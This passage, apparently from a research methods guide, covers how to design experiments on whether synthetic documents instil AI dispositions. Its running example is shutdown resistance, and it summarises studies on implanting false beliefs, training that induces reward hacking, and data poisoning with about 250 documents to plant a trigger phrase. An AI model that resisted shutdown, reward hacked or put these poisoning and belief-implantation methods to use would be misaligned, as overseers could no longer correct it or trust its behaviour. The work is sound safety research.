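Because Orvantil is invented, the model has no earlier exposure to the name or to any link between the name and a behaviour. It may still have been exposed to the behaviour itself. If the documents describe Orvantil as resisting shutdown, the model can draw on stories in its earlier training data about computers that refuse to be switched off, and it may only need to learn that Orvantil is one of them.

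Berglund and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own experiment. GPT-3 could already respond in German, so the documents only had to link that skill to an unfamiliar chatbot. They suggest that a tougher test would use tasks with no examples in pretraining. The problem is worse for dispositions, because a model has already learned associations with AI systems in general. Tice and colleagues found that general discussion of AI in the pretraining data affects how a model behaves, and such discussion could also affect how it plays an invented AI system.

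Earlier training text also affects how easily a new claim can be implanted in a model. Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims and measured the probability the original model assigned to each. This probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in success on most of their tests. Prior exposure can therefore matter even when the claim itself is new, because other training text determines how probable the claim is under the model. Orvantil's resistance to shutdown might be easy to teach simply because earlier text made it probable.

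The choice of name also matters. Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, continued the pretraining of GPT-2, TinyLlama and Phi models on fictional biographies. The models learned new facts more efficiently when the facts were about entities they already knew than when they were about completely new ones. An experiment that uses only invented names may therefore underestimate the effect the same documents would have with a familiar name.

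### Crossing names with behaviours

A researcher can separate these influences by combining new and familiar names with new and familiar behaviours. For example, the familiar name could be ChatGPT and the new one Orvantil. The familiar behaviour could be arguing with an operator who wants to switch the system off. The new behaviour could be listing its unfinished tasks by the number of vowels in their titles and then stopping.

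Each combination needs two copies of the base model. One trains on documents in which the named system behaves in the chosen way, and the other on documents about the same system that never mention shutdown. The test prompt identifies the model as that system and announces a shutdown. The numbers in this table are made up, and each is the difference between two such copies in how often they show the behaviour.

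| | Familiar behaviour: argues against shutdown | New behaviour: sorts its tasks by vowels, then stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar name: ChatGPT** | 46 points. The model may already know the name, the behaviour and a link between them. | 22 points. The model knows the name but has to learn the behaviour and the link. |
| **New name: Orvantil** | 30 points. The model knows the behaviour but has to learn the name and the link. | 12 points. The model has to learn the name, the behaviour and the link. |

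The 12-point effect in the last cell is the best evidence that documents can install a behaviour, because no earlier text described either the system or what it does. If this effect were zero and the one in the cell beside it were still 30 points, that would mean the documents can give an existing behaviour to a new character but can't create a new behaviour.

Comparisons within a column are the easiest to interpret, because the behaviour is the same in both cells. When the behaviour is new, the familiar name adds 10 points (22 − 12). Nobody had written about ChatGPT sorting its tasks by vowels, so these points must come from familiarity with the name. When the behaviour is familiar, the familiar name adds 16 points (46 − 30). The extra 6 points might come from earlier text in which ChatGPT resists shutdown, although a well-known name could also strengthen a well-known behaviour for some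 other reason.

Comparisons along a row are harder to interpret. For Orvantil, the familiar behaviour has an effect 18 points larger than the new one, but this may be because the new one, sorting by vowels, is harder to do. The researcher can check by putting a full instruction in the prompt and measuring how often the untouched model performs each behaviour. Berglund and colleagues made a similar check and found that smaller models were worse at the chatbots' tasks even when the descriptions were in the prompt. It's best to choose behaviours that the model performs about equally well on request, and to use several names and behaviours in each cell so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual choice.

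The test should also include prompts that call the model only "an AI assistant". A model may play Orvantil perfectly when told to and otherwise behave as it did before. This would show that the model had learned from the documents, but not that they had changed its default behaviour, which is usually what alignment researchers want to know.

### The cost of arbitrary behaviour

Sorting tasks by vowels is useful in an experiment because nobody has a reason to do it, but for the same reason it is a poor stand-in for accepting shutdown. A disposition that matters for safety applies in many situations. A model that accepts shutdown because it respects human oversight might also accept corrections or hand over its passwords, and researchers want to know whether training on one of these behaviors also produces the others. The vowel rule has no related behaviors, so the model could learn it as an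 isolated fact, and the experiment would then be informative only about isolated facts.

Arbitrary behaviour may also be unusually easy or hard to teach. No earlier text contradicts the vowel rule, whereas many stories contradict documents about accepting shutdown by showing machines that refuse. But the model also can't use its general understanding of why agents act as they do to learn the vowel rule. We can't tell in advance which difference matters more, so a 12-point effect for the vowel rule is not a lower bound on the effect for shutdown.

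A compromise is to invent a rule with an understandable purpose, such as the charter Baines and colleagues invented for assigning crews to trading runs, or an imaginary procedure by which an AI system hands its work to a colleague before stopping. Researchers have also used preferences among cheeses, which are similarly harmless and easy to score. The closer a rule comes to ordinary ideas of fairness or obedience, the more the model can draw on text from its earlier training, and the less the experiment can establish about installing something new. It therefore makes sense to test an arbitrary behaviour and a meaningful one side by side, instead of looking for a single behaviour that is both realistic and completely new.

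### How long absence lasts

Once an invented concept is published, later models may have seen it in training. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) deliberately added Chang and colleagues' fictional facts to the pretraining data of their French-English models, to create a resource for studying how models acquire and remember facts. The models have 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters and trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. Godey, Antoun and colleagues count 130 fictional entries, while Chang and colleagues report 120. Because of this addition, researchers cannot treat the fortieth government of Mars as an unseen concept in a Gaperon model.

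Godey and colleagues left the effect of the fictional facts for later studies, so we don't know how well the models learned them. Even a few passages among trillions of tokens could still affect a model. The same models trained on texts in which three Latin words come just before a switch from English to French or German. There were 25,600 texts for each language, and each appeared once. Afterwards, the Latin words triggered the switch about 90% of the time in the smallest model and 99% in the largest. These texts far outnumbered the fictional facts and taught a simpler association, but they were also a tiny share of the training data.

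Godey and colleagues announced what they had added, but most contamination would go unannounced, because developers collect text from the web and researchers put their datasets there. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' invented events are on Hugging Face, a public site for models and data. Berglund and colleagues printed the full list of chatbots and their habits in their paper, so a model released in 2026 may well have been trained on text saying that one of them, Pangolin, answers in German.

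The remedy is to treat invented concepts as disposable. Kirchenbauer and colleagues released the code that generates their dataset so that others can generate a new one for each experiment. Researchers can also keep the documents private until the experiments are over and record the date they coined each name. To repeat the study on a newer model, they should write new descriptions as well as new names. If the newer model's corpus contains the old documents, the model may recognise the story of a shipping company's AI system that hands over its work before stopping, even if the system has a new name.

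### Whether models discount fabricated documents

Some critics object to this approach because they think capable models will recognise the documents as fabrications. Nothing else in the corpus mentions Orvantil, and text written by language models has a recognisable style. A model might therefore treat the documents as fiction, and the experiment would then underestimate the influence of real text. The model might even learn that its developers plant false stories.

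Slocum and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the first part of this objection. Their trained model mostly kept to the implanted claims when told that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. It also kept to most of them through four turns of argument with another model. The exceptions were mainly claims, such as the inverse cube law, that contradict basic knowledge. Models hold claims given in the prompt much less firmly. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that models trained on 10,000 documents about a fact resisted pushback better than models that got the fact in their prompt, even when the prompted models had been trained to accept such facts.

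Tests of the model's internal activity give more mixed results. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in Llama 3.1 8B and trained a simple classifier on its internal activity to tell true statements from false ones. The classifier picked out most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed every one about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about events shortly before. A concept that nobody has written about resembles the claims about later events because no earlier text contradicts it, so it should be among the easier things to implant. Even where the classifier succeeded, the model did not necessarily disbelieve the claim, since the classifier may have been responding to quirks of the documents, such as their many words of surprise.

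Obvious signs of fabrication seem to have little effect so far. Slocum and colleagues found no difference between attributing the claims to famous institutions, to invented ones or to nobody at all. However, models can learn to discount a source if their training data contain evidence against it. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots from two fictitious news outlets, and included examples for 40 of the chatbots that showed which outlet was right. When one outlet was right three-quarters of the time, the model followed its description for 92% of the remaining chatbots. A model that had often seen synthetic documents contradicted elsewhere in its training might likewise learn to discount them.

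Slocum and colleagues found that implanting claims worked at least as well in larger models, and still worked when models had information about the technique. But they tested factual claims, and they note that normative beliefs may behave differently. A model could accept that Orvantil exists and always lets its operators switch it off, without adopting the norm that it should do the same.

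## Choosing control documents

Suppose a model trained on documents about Orvantil accepts shutdown more often than the same model without that training. The documents' claim that Orvantil accepts shutdown may be the reason. But the model also went through thousands of extra training steps, on text that was written by another language model and was nearly all about AI systems. The extra training, the text's source or its subject could also have changed the model's behaviour. Control documents let the researcher subtract some of these influences, and the choice of documents determines which ones.

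### What each comparison removes

We can split the change that the target documents bring about into four parts:

g_b(target documents) = training + style + topic + claim

The first part is the effect of further training on any text, which includes forgetting. Style is the effect of the documents' length, format and typical wording. Topic is the effect of a large amount of text about AI systems and off switches, whatever that text asserts. Claim is the effect of asserting that AI systems accept shutdown. The parts may not simply add up in a real model, since a claim could have a stronger effect in one style than in another, but the sum shows which parts each control leaves in.

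In the following made-up example, the copy trained on the target documents accepts shutdown in 60% of scenarios.

| What the control copy trained on | Its score | Lead of the target copy | What the lead includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 40% | 20 points | Training, style, topic and claim |
| Ordinary web text, same number of tokens | 37% | 23 points | Style, topic and claim |
| Documents with the same topic, style, length and generator, but without the claim | 50% | 10 points | Claim |
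| The same kind of documents, making the opposite claim | 45% | 15 points | Claim, plus the effect of the opposite claim |

The target documents raised acceptance by 20 points over the untouched model, but a matched copy without the claim would have raised it by 10. Acceptance was also 15 points higher with the target documents than with the opposite documents. Only a comparison with the matched copy shows that 10 of those 15 points come from the target claim and 5 from the opposite claim.

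Ordinary text is the easiest control to obtain, and it can keep researchers from crediting the documents with an effect of fine-tuning. In their study of the invented charter for assigning crews, Baines and colleagues trained a control model on the same number of tokens of unrelated text. They then fine-tuned all the models on examples of five of the charter's seven clauses. The control model followed those five clauses as fully as the model trained on documents about the charter, so fine-tuning alone was enough to teach them. The documents made a difference only on the two clauses without examples, raising compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B.

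Comparison with a model trained on unrelated text can't show whether the charter's content mattered or whether any documents about dispatching ships would have had the same effect. Baines and colleagues therefore used a third set of documents, in which dispatchers maximise profit. After fine-tuning on examples consistent with both following the charter and maximising profit, the model trained on these documents made the most profitable choice 92% of the time, while the charter model usually followed the charter. The documents' shared topic can't explain this difference.

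### Writing a matched set

The researcher can write matched documents by listing document ideas and having one language model write several versions of each. In one story, for example, a technician visits a warehouse to replace a server. In the target version, she switches off the AI system that runs the conveyor belts, and the system saves its work and stops. In the matched version, she leaves it running. In the opposite version, the system locks her out of the control panel. The researcher then checks that the sets have similar lengths, document types and common words, and trains on each set in the same order.

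Researchers have to judge how closely a control document should match. The matched story above doesn't mention shutdown, so the contrast includes the effect of shutdown as a topic. A manual that explains where the off switch is, without describing what the system does, would be a closer match. But readers expect the switch in a manual to work, so this document comes close to making the target claim.

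Opposite documents may backfire if they rely on negation. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes "negation neglect", models' difficulty in learning negated and conditional statements from pretraining-style text. A document asserting that Orvantil "never resists shutdown" might strengthen the association between Orvantil and resistance. It's safer to describe what the system does than what it doesn't do. For the same reason, matched documents should omit the claim rather than deny it.

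Researchers can also use matching to study features other than the claim. Baines and colleagues replaced the documents that demonstrated two of the charter's clauses with the same number of tokens describing those clauses in general terms. This reduced the gain on the two clauses in both models they tested, which suggests that the demonstrations had produced part of that gain.

### Negative controls

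In epidemiology, a negative control is a treatment or an outcome that should show no effect if the researcher's account is right. *Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) popularised the idea as a way to detect bias in studies without random assignment. Suppose that elderly people who have had a flu vaccine are less likely to die in winter. Broken bones can serve as a negative-control outcome, because the vaccine can't prevent them. If the vaccinated people also break fewer bones, they were probably healthier to begin with.

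Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) explain in *Negative controls and how to use them* that negative controls came from experimental science, where researchers often run a test without the key ingredient. Matched documents that omit the claim are a negative control in this sense. If the claim explains a change in behaviour, training on these documents should not produce the same change. If it does, that explanation is at least incomplete.

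Bots and colleagues require that a negative-control outcome not be caused by the treatment and that it be open to the same biases as the outcome of interest. The second condition is easy to neglect. A researcher might check that training on shutdown stories doesn't change arithmetic scores, but a general shift in tone could change a model's answers about shutdown without affecting its arithmetic. Questions about whether an AI system should obey its operator in other matters share more of the biases, but the treatment itself might affect the answers, which would violate the first condition. A question about whether a shop assistant should follow a manager's instructions may be a reasonable compromise.

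A natural negative-control outcome for invented concepts is belief in things the documents never mention. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained models on documents describing hidden habits of AI systems, then asked whether unrelated things were real. Before training, Qwen3 14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real, and Harry Potter 1%. After training, the figures were 53% and 55%. These models had already been post-trained. When the researchers instead trained the base model and added the resulting change in weights to the post-trained one, the figures were 18% and 25%, lower but still well above those before training. A model that comes to believe in Orvantil may therefore have become more likely to believe in invented things generally.

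With many negative controls, a researcher can estimate how large the stray effects usually are. Bots and colleagues describe a method that does this by fitting a normal distribution to the effects found for the controls. Its inventors used 37 controls in one application and 67 in another. For example, a researcher could measure how training on shutdown stories changes 50 unrelated attitudes. If those attitudes shift by 4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points after allowing for sampling noise, an 8-point shift in accepting shutdown is only 1.3 standard deviations above the average. An ordinary significance test would make the shift look much more significant because it compares the 8 points with zero.

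Bots and colleagues also advise deciding in advance what counts as a null result. A test with 50 scenarios could easily miss a 10-point effect of the control documents, so "not significant" is a poor definition of a null. Even a real null can mislead because, as *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* points out, two opposing biases may cancel. For example, matched documents might raise acceptance of shutdown through their topic but lower it by damaging the model, leaving a total effect close to zero.

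### State media as a test case

A study of political news has some of the best-matched control documents so far. Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated whether the Chinese government's control of the press affects what language models write about China, in *State media control influences large language models* (2026). They found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from the web, shared long passages with news that the state had scripted or curated. Among documents mentioning particular political leaders and institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%. Many commercial models have probably trained on such text already.

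For their training experiment, the researchers therefore chose Llama 2 13B, an older model whose pretraining data included very little Chinese. They argue that it had seen almost no news coordinated by the Chinese state. The model was also small enough to train on a single GPU, yet competent enough to write sensible answers. They continued its pretraining separately on three sets of Chinese documents:

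- **Scripted news:** newspaper articles that an earlier analysis had attributed to the government's propaganda apparatus.
- **Non-scripted news:** other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones in topic, year and length.
- **General web text:** documents from CulturaX, matched only in length, after the researchers had removed any that overlapped noticeably with state-coordinated text.

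The news articles came from a sample of about a million, published by 46 newspapers between 2012 and 2022. The researchers used a topic model to sort the articles into broad groups, then tried to match each scripted article with a non-scripted one. They discarded the 12.7% of scripted articles that had no match, which left 41,517 articles in each set. They also put the two sets in the same order of topic, year and length.

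Training ran to 64,000 examples, and the researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400. They fine-tuned each copy and the original model on the same English instructions, then asked both 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged which model's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government. According to the study's companion page, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, there is no difference between the models if GPT-4o picks the copy's answer 50% of the time.

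After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Non-scripted news and general web text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on 64,000 examples of web text answered yes. The model trained on non-scripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the one trained on scripted news described China as a democracy.

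The effect of the web text is harder to explain than the effect of news from state-controlled papers. Waight and colleagues suggest that Chinese writing may be more favourable to China than English writing is, even without state involvement. State influence may also have remained in the web text, because their filter only removed documents that shared wording with state-coordinated news. People can repeat the government's opinions in their own words, and the researchers acknowledge that they captured almost none of this indirect influence. A third possibility is that Llama 2 had been trained on so little Chinese that further training on any Chinese text changed its answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because all three sets also made its English answers about China somewhat more favourable.

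As a negative-control outcome, the researchers also asked similar questions about Germany, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The effects were much smaller, so the training had not simply made the model complimentary about governments.

Comparing the two kinds of news removes the effects of language, newspaper style, date and broad topic, leaving mostly the effect of the scripting. The comparison probably understates the influence of state control as a whole, since the control articles also came from state-controlled papers. The topic groups were broad, so a scripted article about local politics might be paired with one about a quite different local event. A rate of 80% measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. The researchers partly addressed this by having GPT-4o rate each answer separately, and scripted news again had the largest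 effect.

The main conclusions also held for Llama 3.1 8B. However, the effects of all three sets shrank when the researchers translated the instruction data into Chinese. The size of the contrast therefore depends on the post-training, even when every copy receives the same post-training.

### Aligned and misaligned stories

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, March 2026) found that the target and opposite documents often had nearly the same effect. The researchers started with a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, and made three versions after pretraining. They trained one on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AI systems face a difficult choice and take the aligned action, and another on the same number in which the AI systems take the misaligned action. The third version skipped this stage.

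The documents came from the dataset of Tice and colleagues and included news articles, lecture transcripts, film synopses and science fiction. The documents also explained why the AI system had rejected the alternative. All three models then received the same post-training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. OpenAI left out safety training, which could have hidden or exaggerated differences between the models. The models ended up with similar general capabilities.

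| Type of test | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about scenarios like those in the documents | Aligned documents gave the best behaviour, no documents came second, and misaligned documents came last |
| Seven tests of written answers, on subjects such as deception, sabotage and blackmail | Both sets of documents gave behaviour as good as no documents or better, and on five tests they were about equal |
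| Tests in which the model acts as an agent, such as impossible coding tasks that tempt it to cheat | No significant average difference between the three |

The multiple-choice results are consistent with models imitating the AI systems they read about, though the gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues found. The written answers don't fit this account. The model trained on misaligned documents did better than the one trained on aligned documents on a benchmark of concern for human well-being, but worse in a scenario that gave the model a strong incentive to blackmail someone.

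A researcher who compared the aligned documents only with no documents would have concluded that the aligned documents made the model's written answers better aligned. The results with the opposite documents show that the aligned behaviour in the stories was probably not the reason. OpenAI suggests that both sets made alignment more salient to the model, perhaps helping it learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. It also mentions the documents might have made the models better at noticing that they were being tested.

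Some of the improvement may simply have come from training on another 340 million tokens of text, whatever the topic, because the untreated model had no extra training. A fourth model, trained on the same amount of ordinary text, would have helped to separate the effect of the topic from that of extra training. The study also had only one run per condition, so chance may account for some of the differences between tests. OpenAI notes that larger amounts of text, other kinds of documents or earlier training might work better, so its results are weak evidence against alignment documents in general.

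### Opposite claims about reward hacking

The Anthropic experiment on reward hacking shows how opposite documents can share an unintended influence. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents from parallel facts. In one set, Claude always reward hacks when it gets the chance, while in the other it never does and aims to fulfil the user's intent. Neither set contains demonstrations of reward hacking, and both use words about reward hacking and machine learning at similar rates.

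The match was imperfect because the pro-hacking set had three additional facts and 149.9 million tokens, compared with 92.3 million in the anti-hacking set. Most of the change came so early in training that this difference in size probably mattered little. The table gives results for XL, the largest model in an internal series, and for a Haiku base model. The second measure is how often the model's private reasoning was about maximising its reward.

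| Model and measure | No documents | Pro-hacking documents | Anti-hacking documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| XL, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The two sets of documents had opposite effects on reward hacking itself in both models, which neither extra training nor the shared topic can easily explain. Results were less consistent in smaller models. The pro-hacking documents did not increase reward hacking in one of them, for reasons the researchers don't know, and the anti-hacking documents did not reduce it in another, which struggled to give coherent answers.

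Both the pro-hacking and the anti-hacking documents increased reasoning about reward. Hu and colleagues think this is because some anti-hacking documents argue that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. The two sets took opposite positions on reward hacking, but both presented reward as something a model should care about. In the XL model, the difference between the two sets is 5.1 points, while the difference between the pro-hacking documents and no documents is 6.8. The smaller figure leaves out the increase common to both sets, which can be detected only by comparison with the untreated model.

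The researchers also found that models trained on the synthetic documents wrote fewer correct Python functions than models without continued pretraining. Because the study had no ordinary-text control, we can't tell whether the synthetic documents caused this or whether any further training would have.

### Two reasons for the same preferences

Control documents can contradict the target documents or give a different reason for the same behaviour. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They wrote two model specs (documents in which a developer describes how its model should behave) that favoured the same cheeses, for example cream cheese over Brie. One spec explained these preferences by the value of affordable things and the other by attachment to American culture. The researchers trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents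 about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

The models generalized differently from the same conversations. The first preferred cheaper items in unrelated areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Each set of documents acts as a control for the other. Since each model moved toward the value in its own documents, the extra training and the shared subject of cheese can't explain the difference. The documents had a weaker effect in models given general instruction training without the cheese conversations, so the documents seem to work largely by changing what the model learns from later examples.

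Llama's earlier training presumably covered thrift and American culture, so the specs may only have linked the cheeses to values the model had already learned. An invented value, such as a preference for products whose names come early in the alphabet, would be a stricter test.

Li and colleagues also used matched documents to study whether explaining the reasons for a rule helps. They wrote three specs with the same five core rules. The first had only the rules, the second added explanations of the values behind them, and the third added more detailed rules until it was as long as the second. The training data for all three had the same number of tokens. With the bare rules, a Qwen2.5 model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify harmful actions 20% of the time. The figure was 12% with the more detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. The third spec was a necessary control because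 extra detail alone could produce an 8-point improvement, so comparing only the first two specs would not show how much of the 18-point improvement came from explaining values.

### Why no document is neutral

Ideally, the control documents would not affect the behaviour under study. But prior exposure can alter the effect of control documents as well as target documents, so a set that doesn't change the behaviour in one model might change it in another.

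Consider a control set in which AI systems accept shutdown in half of the stories and resist it in the other half. This looks neutral. Suppose that training moves a model part of the way from its old acceptance rate toward the rate in the documents:

new rate = (1 − w) × old rate + w × rate in the documents

Here w is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the documents pull. With w = 0.5, two models with different pasts would behave like this:

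| Training documents | Model that starts at 20% | Model that starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% |
| AI systems accept shutdown in every story | 60% | 90% |
| They accept it in half of the stories | 35% | 65% |
| They resist it in every story | 10% | 40% |

The balanced stories raise the first model's rate by 15 points and lower the second's by 15. Compared with no documents, the target documents have an effect of 40 points in the first model and 10 in the second. Compared with the opposite documents, they have an effect of 50 points in both. In this simple case, using opposite documents removes the influence of the starting rate, but prior exposure could still affect the result because w could be smaller in a model that has already seen a lot of related text.

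Documents that don't mention shutdown aren't reliably neutral either. They may strengthen whatever the model associates with AI systems in general, which could be rebellion in a model trained on a lot of science fiction and obedience in one trained on product manuals. Even a change in ordinary text can affect results. Tice and colleagues studied a model whose pretraining data included documents about misaligned AI systems. To their surprise, its rate of misaligned answers fell substantially within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of such documents stayed the same. The new mix included practice with multiple-choice questions, so the model may have become better at taking the test, or the other new text may have changed its behaviour.

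Two or more controls with different weaknesses are therefore more informative than one. If the target copy has a similar lead over ordinary text and over matched documents, style and topic probably matter little. If the leads differ, as in the made-up example with 23 and 10 points, the difference estimates how much style and topic contribute. The researcher can also have two language models each write a set of matched documents. If the lead appears with only one set, it is more likely to come from a peculiarity of that set than from the claim.

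## Varying the amount of added text

Comparing target documents with control documents measures the effect of only one amount of added text, and a weak effect may only mean that the model had already trained on plenty of similar text. Training several copies of the model on different amounts shows how the effect changes with the amount added, which narrows the possible explanations.

### Building a dose series

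A copy trained on 100 million tokens of stories has normally taken many more training steps than one trained on 1 million, so a simple comparison mixes the effect of the stories with the effect of longer training. To avoid this, the researcher can give every copy the same total number of tokens, the same number of steps and the same learning-rate schedule (the plan for how large each update to the model is). Only the mix changes, with target documents replacing control documents. In this example, each run has 200 million tokens, half of them replay data, and each document is about 500 tokens long:

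| Target tokens | Control tokens | Target documents | Target share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million | 0 | 0% |
| 1 million | 99 million | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| 3 million | 97 million | 6,000 | 1.5% |
| 10 million | 90 million | 20,000 | 5% |
| 30 million | 70 million | 60,000 | 15% |
| 100 million | 0 | 200,000 | 50% |

Each dose is about three times the previous one because the researcher doesn't know where the behaviour will start to change. If the doses rose in equal steps of 20 million tokens and the model needed only 2 million, every copy except the first would get the same score. Within a series, each set of documents should include all of the next smaller set, so that an unusually good batch of stories can't put a bump in the curve. The researcher can then repeat the series with a new random seed and selection of documents.

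Training one copy on the largest dose and testing versions saved along the way takes less compute than training a separate copy for each dose. The study of Chinese state media got its dose curve this way. But a version saved a tenth of the way through has had only a tenth of the training, and its learning rate may still be high. Tice and colleagues saw misaligned answers fall during their midtraining run, and anyone who read that run as a dose curve would wrongly conclude that documents about misaligned AI improve alignment.

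Baines and colleagues used another design, in which total training grows with the dose. They trained separate copies on between 1 million and 1 billion tokens, with equal amounts of target text and replay data, and trained control models on matching amounts of unrelated text. This makes the comparison with controls fair at each dose, but differences between doses also reflect longer training. The smallest model, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma, did not change its behaviour at 1, 5 or 50 million tokens. Larger models did, so the lack of an effect in a small model is weak evidence about how a large one would respond.

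### Documents, tokens, repetitions and share

In the table above, the number of documents, the amount of distinct content and the share of the mix all rise together, but they can be varied separately. Ten million tokens could be 20,000 documents that each appear once or 2,000 that each appear ten times. The share is 5% either way, but the second set has a tenth of the distinct content. To separate number from share, the researcher can keep the same 20,000 documents and double the rest of the mix. This roughly halves their share but makes the run longer, so the control run has to be longer too.

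The experiments on compassion for animals show that comparing models by document count alone can be misleading. Brazilek and Tidmarsh report that a model trained on about 3,000 documents scored 76.8% on their test, one trained on 2,700 scored 55.7%, and one trained on 1,000 scored 46.7%. Scores rose with the count, but the 1,000-document model started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, while the other two started from a version that had already been through post-training. The 2,700-document model was also trained on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples before its test. When Grok-4-Fast wrote the 1,000 documents instead of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, using the same template, the score was 37.3%, though with only one training run for each it's hard to know how much of the 9-point gap is noise.

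Brazilek and Tidmarsh also compared the 76.8% model with one trained on a similar number of question-and-answer pairs, which scored 40.4%. The second model learned only from the answers, which were short, so it trained on 0.19 million relevant tokens. The first trained on 5.12 million, about 27 times as many. They acknowledge that this prevents a clean comparison of the two formats. A dose series for each format would show whether training on the pairs produces equally high scores when the token counts are equal.

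The result with 2,700 documents is the best controlled, because a copy of Llama trained on the same number of documents about urban density scored 44.8%, 11 points lower. A few thousand documents can therefore make a measurable difference to this model. We can't tell whether 300 would have been enough, whether 30,000 would have done more, or how much writing about animal welfare Llama had already trained on.

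### When earlier text has used up the effect

Suppose that each additional story changes behaviour less than the one before. A simple formula with this property is

y = c + A(E + D)/(E + D + K)

Here y is the rate at which the model accepts shutdown, E is its prior exposure to such stories, and D is the added dose, both in millions of tokens. A model with no exposure would score c, and unlimited exposure would raise the score by A. K is the amount of text that produces half that rise. The formula is only an illustration, and nobody has shown that dispositions follow it.

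If K = 100 and the researcher adds D = 50, the gain depends heavily on E:

- With E = 0, the gain is A × 50/150 = 0.33A.
- With E = 400, the gain is A × (450/550 − 400/500) = 0.018A.

If A is 60 points, the same stories raise acceptance by 20 points in the first model and by about 1 in the second. An experiment on the second model would probably detect no effect, even though such stories have a large effect on a model that hasn't seen them.

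One might hope that a full dose series would reveal which kind of model it is. To see why it can't, we can rewrite the formula as

y = (c + A) − AK/(E + K + D)

Even perfect measurements at every dose determine only three quantities: c + A, AK and E + K. There are four unknowns, so models with very different pasts can have exactly the same curve:

| Prior exposure | c | A | K | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
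| None | 60 | 10 | 500 | 0 |
| Moderate | 45 | 25 | 200 | 300 |
| Heavy | 20 | 50 | 100 | 400 |

All three models accept shutdown 60% of the time before the experiment, reach 65% after 500 million tokens, and approach 70% as the amount of added text grows. The stories can only have a small effect on the first model, while they have a large effect on the third, most of which happened during pretraining.

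The curve does limit E. Since E + K is 500, prior exposure can't be more than 500 million tokens. An acceptance rate also can't be negative, so c is at least 0 and A is at most 70, which makes K at least 71 and E at most 429.

To calculate E itself, the researcher has to know c. If c is 20, then A is 50, K is 100 and E is 400. The researcher can't get c from the baseline measurement, which the earlier text has already affected. The score expected from random guessing doesn't supply c either, because a model that had never read about shutdown might still lean one way after reading about obedient employees. The direct way to measure c is to pretrain a similar model without the relevant text.

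An invented concept removes the problem. If both the name and the behaviour are new, E is 0, the baseline equals c, and the curve determines A and K. Using that K to estimate prior exposure to a familiar concept requires assuming that the two concepts are equally easy to learn. Under that assumption, if K is 100 for Orvantil and E + K is 500 for ordinary shutdown stories, E is 400. But Ou and colleagues found that models learn new facts more efficiently about entities they already know.

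The formula also treats old and new text as having the same effect per token. A passing joke about HAL 9000 early in pretraining may affect the model much less than a story devoted to shutdown at the end. If ten old tokens have the effect of one new token, an E of 400 million corresponds to 4 billion tokens of old text. Some old text may have the opposite effect. E is therefore best understood as the amount of new text that would have the same effect as the model's earlier training.

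A large gain is more informative than a null result. For a given E and D, the gain is greatest when K = √(E(E + D)), and it is then

A × (√(E + D) − √E)/(√(E + D) + √E)

On a scale from 0 to 100, A can't exceed 100. The gain is then at most 17 points if prior exposure equals the added dose, and at most 3 points if it is eight times the dose. A gain of 30 points would mean that prior exposure was less than half the added dose. By the same reasoning, the 11-point difference in compassion for animals would mean that Llama's earlier training had no more effect than about 5,000 of the new documents. These limits assume that each document has less effect than the one before.

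### Thresholds

Research on data poisoning gives reason to doubt that assumption. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who plants documents in a training corpus to make the model produce gibberish after a particular phrase. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 of these documents. The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model but only 0.00016% for the largest, so the number of documents mattered much more than their share.

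The jump between 100 and 250 documents doesn't fit the saturation formula. The trigger was new to these models, so E was 0, and the formula implies that 100 documents have at least 40% of the effect of 250. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by the rise in perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns text a low probability. Perplexity rose by more than 200 with 250 documents, so it should have risen by at least 80 with 100. They counted any rise above 50 as a success, but 100 documents were not enough to reach that threshold.

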